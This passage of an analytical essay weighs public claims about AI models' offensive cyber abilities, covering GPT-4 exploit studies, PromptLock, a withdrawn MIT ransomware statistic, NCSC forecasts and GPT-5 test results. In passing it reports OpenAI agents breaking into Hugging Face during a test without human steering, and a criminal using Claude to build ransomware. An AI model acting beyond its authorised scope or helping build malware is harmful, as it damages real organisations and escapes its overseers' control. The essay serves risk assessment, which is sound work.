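AISI's test on Zero Energy in December is already going through the same process. The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose summary says that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AISI tested the models' capability, which is the subject of the title, but didn't test the risk to all organisations that the summary describes.

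The result itself could go into a briefing in at least three ways:

1. GPT-6.2 Astra took over one simulated company network in 12 runs out of 12, with its safeguards off, no human help and nobody responding to alarms.
2. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over many reasonably secure company networks if its safeguards are off and nobody responds to alarms.
3. AI can now break into any company.

AISI's evidence fully supports the first version, though a careful writer would also mention the misconfigured router.

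The second version generalises from one network to many. Twelve successes are good evidence that the model would succeed again on Zero Energy, but all twelve were on that same network, so the sample size for generalising to other companies is closer to one. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the generalisation more plausible, since it involved another of OpenAI's models and a real company. On the present evidence, the second version is reasonable if "many" is changed to "some".

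The third version leaves out every condition. It's also probably false, because AI defenders completely stopped AI attackers on some of the networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, although those attackers used older models. Writing that AI can only hack simulations would distort the result just as badly in the other direction. The corrected second version is the right one to show the board of a company that relies on automatic blocking and has nobody watching its alarms at the weekend.

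## Which claims overreached and which undersold?

A claim about AI and hacking overreaches if it goes further than the evidence its author had at the time. It undersells if it stops short of that evidence, or if it proves too cautious within the period it covers, or within about a year if it gives no period. A claim can overreach and still come true later. A company that announced in 2023 that AI could break into reasonably secure networks would have been guessing, even though two models did so in a simulation in 2026.

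Only the second definition allows a claim to be judged in hindsight. The field moves fast, so a careful claim can end up undersold even if it was reasonable when it was made.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

The widely repeated claim that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of known vulnerabilities comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the victim hasn't patched. The researchers collected 15 of these, all in open-source software, and rebuilt each one in an isolated test environment. They gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search and, in the main experiment, the public description of the flaw.

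| Test | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| With the description, at least one success in five tries | 87% (13 of 15 flaws) |
| With the description, average for a single try | 40% |
| Without the description | 7% (1 of 15 flaws) |

Fifteen flaws are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for 13 successes is wide, at about 62% to 96%. It also applies only to flaws like these, because the researchers left out any they couldn't reproduce.

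The description seems to have given GPT-4 more than the flaw's location. Without it, the model identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them.

Fang and colleagues stated the condition about descriptions clearly in their abstract. They overreached in the introduction, where they asked whether AI agents could "autonomously hack real-world deployments" and answered yes. The flaws were real, but they never tested the agent on a deployed system that somebody was running and defending. The comparison with other tools was also weaker than it looked. Two standard vulnerability scanners scored zero, but the researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws and noted that scanners can't exploit flaws by themselves.

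"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for an expert. The first figure was measured, but the second assumed that an expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour.

Two later surveys of research on AI agents report the 87% differently. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) says that GPT-4 achieved it "when given CVE descriptions". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) leaves those words out and describes the attacker's knowledge as "black-box", which could easily suggest that the agent started with no information about the flaw. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 achieved 7%.

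Later events support the broader claim better than the evidence given for it in April 2024. By 2026, models were much better at exploiting known flaws, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which counts as a real-world deployment.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered a new type of ransomware, which it called PromptLock. As it ran, the program used an open language model to write scripts that could copy or encrypt a victim's files. ESET considered it a proof of concept, but added that "the threat it represents is very real". ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity (2025), called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware and said that nobody had spotted it in actual attacks.

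On the same day, *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) reported that ESET had found the ransomware "in the wild". In security, that phrase normally means that malware is attacking real victims, so the article claimed something ESET had denied.

PromptLock turned out to be an academic experiment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at New York University had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, and ESET found it there without knowing who had made it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned this two days after the announcement. The prototype doesn't work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, but its lead author, Md Raz, thinks criminals are probably developing similar tools.

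ESET updated its article on 3 September but maintained that its findings were still valid because the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible as a description of the code, but most readers take "ransomware discovered" to mean that criminals have made or used some, and ESET had no evidence of that. The prototype shows that such a program can be built, which is what the university team had set out to demonstrate.

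Better but less dramatic evidence about criminals came out the same week. Infosecurity Magazine also describes a case from Anthropic's August threat report in which a criminal used Claude to develop, improve and distribute several versions of ransomware. Claude helped write the malware but, as far as the account shows, didn't run inside it. Dismissing the whole subject after the PromptLock mix-up would have meant dismissing this case too.

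### Did AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?

The clearest overreach is in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's business school. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote, "In 2023 – 2024, AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a security company.

Later in the paper, the 80% has a different meaning. It is the share of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks that the paper attributes to "AI-enabled" groups (2,272 attacks, or 80.83%). The paper lists eight such groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. The count therefore includes every attack by a group considered AI-enabled, whether or not AI played any part in the attack. By this method, one AI-written email from LockBit would have been enough for all 815 of its attacks to count as AI-driven.

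The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also thin. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025, experts warn", which is a prediction about the year after the attacks being counted. For FunkSec, it cites a report by the security company Check Point that is at least about the group's use of AI. But if AI had driven all of FunkSec's attacks and nobody else's, the AI-driven share would have been 2.6%. Elsewhere the paper describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that didn't use AI.

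Claims about the figure got stronger as it spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks, that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and that criminals were deploying AI agents to run whole ransomware campaigns autonomously.

Two well-known security researchers, Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, then read the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it was untrue of many groups he monitored. MIT removed the paper and posted a note saying it was being updated. According to Techzine, MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable,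 but the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", made a stronger claim.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for 2023 and 2024, so the true share is uncertain. A later rise in AI use can't support the claim, because the claim was about those two years.

Beaumont went too far as well. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His evidence was that companies investigating break-ins still found that they began with stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This is good evidence about how intruders get in, but it doesn't show who or what wrote their malware. By then Anthropic had reported on the criminal who used Claude to make ransomware.

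### What the NCSC thought unlikely

Government forecasters mostly erred in the other direction. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyberattacks were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". No public case from 2024 contradicts this. The agency also assumed no major breakthrough in AI over the forecast's two years, and recommended keeping this assumption under review.

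The assessment was less accurate on details. One of its tables estimates how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack over the two years. For moving through a victim's network, the NCSC expected "minimal uplift" for skilled attackers and none for beginners. Within that period, Anthropic reported two campaigns in which Claude did some of this work. Nobody measured the uplift in either campaign, but "minimal" looks too low.

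The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. It says the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone steering them. This counts against the forecast, which refers to the "development" of such attacks, because it showed that the capability existed. The forecast might still hold if it was only about hostile attackers, since the break-in was an accident and no public case has yet shown a criminal or spy running such an advanced attack with no human direction.

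On the NCSC's scale, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, so about three in ten such forecasts should turn out wrong, and one miss isn't evidence of poor judgement. The addition about skilled attackers is harder to defend because it gives no probability and doesn't allow for the 25–35% of cases in which the first sentence would be wrong. A reader who remembered only that people "will need to remain in the loop" would have been much more certain than the analysts were. They had warned near the beginning that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55–75% chance on their scale.

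Other predictions in the May 2025 assessment have proved largely accurate. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. This closely matches the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, none of which involved new vulnerabilities. It also expected most groups to rely on commercial and open models instead of building their own.

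The agency's tone has since changed. When it warned of an attack on critical infrastructure in November 2026, it also judged China likely to be the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In December, 19 months after the "unlikely" forecast, the NCSC wrote of a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack.

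### GPT-5 in better hands

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the main version, gpt-5-thinking, as comparable to the older o3 at hacking in its safety report. Without hints, the model solved none of five simulated network attacks in 30 runs of each. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models fell below its "High" threshold for cyber risk.

A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one of the five attacks in two of its 30 runs. OpenAI thought this was probably because the smaller model typically worked for longer before stopping. If so, the larger model's score of zero partly reflected when it stopped, and the test may have understated what it could do.

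The outside tester, then called Pattern Labs and now Irregular, found more improvement. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, but none of the four hard ones. In its own account, Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was not yet "a dependable offensive security tool" and described moments when the model identified the right way forward but didn't act on it. A person or a coordinating program could correct this kind of mistake more easily than a lack of knowledge.

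XBOW, the company whose AI had topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, had such a program. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, describe what happened when they put GPT-5 into their system in place of a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models:

| Measure | Older models in XBOW's system | GPT-5 in XBOW's system |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
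| Typical number of steps to an exploit (median) | 24 | 17 |
| False reports in one class of flaw | 18% | None |
| Live targets hacked in the same time | – | Nearly twice as many |

XBOW sells this system, and its headline is easy to misread. Both columns of the table are results from XBOW's system, so they show how much better GPT-5 did than the older models within that system. They don't show how much the system improved GPT-5, which would require running GPT-5 on the same targets without it. The older models didn't include o3, so the figures don't directly contradict OpenAI's comparison. De Moor and Ziegler say only that they "didn't get much joy out of o3".

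Still, the results are strong evidence that OpenAI's tests missed a real improvement. Lin and colleagues' tests with ARTEMIS also showed how much GPT-5's results depended on the scaffold.

OpenAI had a good defence, since it had written that its results were probably "lower bounds" and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially. de Moor and Ziegler quoted this caveat and said they weren't disputing OpenAI's assessment. The claim undersold the model mainly to readers who took "comparable to o3" to mean what GPT-5 could do for any user.

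The reassurance about the model series didn't last long either. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model released with safeguards for High cyber capability. This doesn't show that OpenAI had misclassified GPT-5, because GPT-5.4 was newer and more capable.

### The verdicts

The table adds claims from earlier in the story. Several have two verdicts, one for when the claim was made and one for how it turned out.

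| Claim | Date | Evidence at the time | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 (NCSC) | January 2024 | Intelligence and other sources, mostly unpublished | No public counterexample from 2024 | Fair, but too low on help inside networks |
| AI agents can hack real-world deployments (Fang and colleagues) | April 2024 | 13 of 15 known flaws in a test environment, with descriptions | Much stronger models and a real intrusion by 2026 | Overreached, later came true |
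| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks (Siegel and colleagues) | April 2025 | All attacks by eight groups | MIT took the paper down | Overreached, never supported |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 (NCSC) | May 2025 | Intelligence and other sources, mostly unpublished | The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 | Undersold |
| GPT-5 is comparable to o3 at hacking (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Hacking exercises and five simulated attacks | Much better results in XBOW's system | Undersold, with a clear caveat |
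| AI-powered ransomware is "in the wild" (Witts) | August 2025 | Files on a scanning site | A university had made it | Overreached, wrong about PromptLock |
| AI did 80–90% of "the campaign" (Anthropic) | November 2025 | An estimate covering tactical work only | No published calculation | Overreached, can't be checked |
| AI's cyber time horizon doubles every 8 months (AISI) | November 2025 | Models going back to 2023 | Revised to 4.7 months by February, then exceeded | Undersold |
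| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 198 reviewed reports, not chosen at random | People had confirmed 1,094 by late May | Ahead of its evidence, probably right |
| Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weak networks (AISI) | April 2026 | 3 complete runs out of 10 | A newer version did better in May | Fair |
| Models capable of "devastating" attacks are months away (Basford Canales) | June 2026 | An official statement with no test results | Much stronger models, but no known devastating attack | Overreached, still unsettled |
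| AI is getting better at "hacking power, water systems" (headline of Sabin's article) | October 2026 | Attack plans that nobody carried out | No newer public test | Overreached |
| Low scores reflect the limits of "frontier LLMs" (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*) | 2026 | Several open models at 17–27% on Cybench | Leading closed models had already reached about 80% | Undersold from the start |

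These 13 claims aren't a random sample, so counting the verdicts doesn't show whether overreaching or underselling is more common. Overreaches are also easier to find because they draw critics, like those who forced MIT to take down its paper. When an agency's forecast is too low, the agency just publishes a new forecast.

### How the two errors arise

Most of the claims that overreached left out a condition. Claims about GPT-4's figure left out that the model had been given a description of the vulnerability, those about PromptLock left out that nobody had seen it in an attack, and those about Anthropic's percentage left out the word "tactical". The original source stated the condition in each case, so a reader could have found the mistake by checking it.

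The 80% paper fits this pattern less well. Its claim is less wrong with the full wording, "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", restored, but there is still almost no evidence for the number. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities went beyond its evidence in another way, by extrapolating from a small sample, though the sample turned out to be fairly representative.

The usual explanation for underselling, that people treat a failed test as a lasting limit, covers only some cases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is a clear example, but GPT-5 is one only if the reader ignores OpenAI's caveat. The NCSC's forecast and AISI's eight-month doubling time instead undersold because they were projected from past progress, and progress then accelerated.

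More of the cases fit a looser pattern, in which overreaching claims mostly extended a result to other situations, such as from a sandbox to a live company, and underselling claims mostly extended it to later dates or to users with better tools. An author can therefore avoid one mistake and still make the other. AISI avoided both in April 2026 when it warned against reading too much into Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower, which a newer version of the model completed the next month.

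### Which error costs more?

The case for worrying more about underselling is that preparation is slow. Patching often takes organisations months, and replacing old industrial equipment can take years, so those who wait for proof of an attack may have no time left to prepare. In early November 2026, as Martin reported, the maintainers of Linux alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. When the NCSC confirmed a rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later, it had been under way since September, so a company that had waited for confirmation before patching was already late.

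Preparing can also make sense when an attack is unlikely. If protection costs a company £1 million and would prevent an attack costing £20 million (both invented figures), it's worth buying when the chance of that attack is above 5%. At the 25–35% that the NCSC means by "unlikely", the expected loss is £5 million to £7 million. With these figures, a director who heard "unlikely" in May 2025 and decided to wait would have made a mistake even if the forecast was calibrated.

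People who worry more about overreach point out that attention and money are limited. TechRadar warned that exaggerating criminals' use of AI could distort priorities, and Beaumont objected to the MIT paper because the incidents he saw were still caused by familiar ways in. Suppose a company expects ten attempted break-ins, nine through stolen passwords or old flaws and one with new AI malware. Fixing passwords and patching might stop six of the nine, while a special defence against AI malware can stop at most one. If the board reads a headline and comes to believe that eight of the ten attacks are "AI-driven", it may buy the special defence. The label is a poor guide to what the company needs, because an AI agent can use a stolen password too.

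Overreach can also make people disbelieve later warnings that are better supported. News of the MIT withdrawal came in November 2025, the same month as Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, and Beaumont was a prominent critic of both. He had separate grounds for doubting Anthropic, which had published nothing that outsiders could check, so the first episode may not have caused the second reaction. But a security team that had just seen an 80% figure withdrawn had good reason to be suspicious of a claim of 80–90%.

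Whether overreach or underselling does more harm depends on what the audience would do with the claim. If an exaggerated warning leads a company to patch its software and turn on multi-factor authentication, it does little harm, because the company needed to do those things anyway. It does more harm if the company buys the wrong product or stops listening to warnings. For a water utility with controllers that will take five years to replace, underselling is probably the worse mistake, since a false alarm would cost it some money early, while a late start could leave it exposed for years. Overreach is more dangerous for a small firm with one part-time IT worker, because nobody installs updates while that worker spends a week on an imaginary threat.
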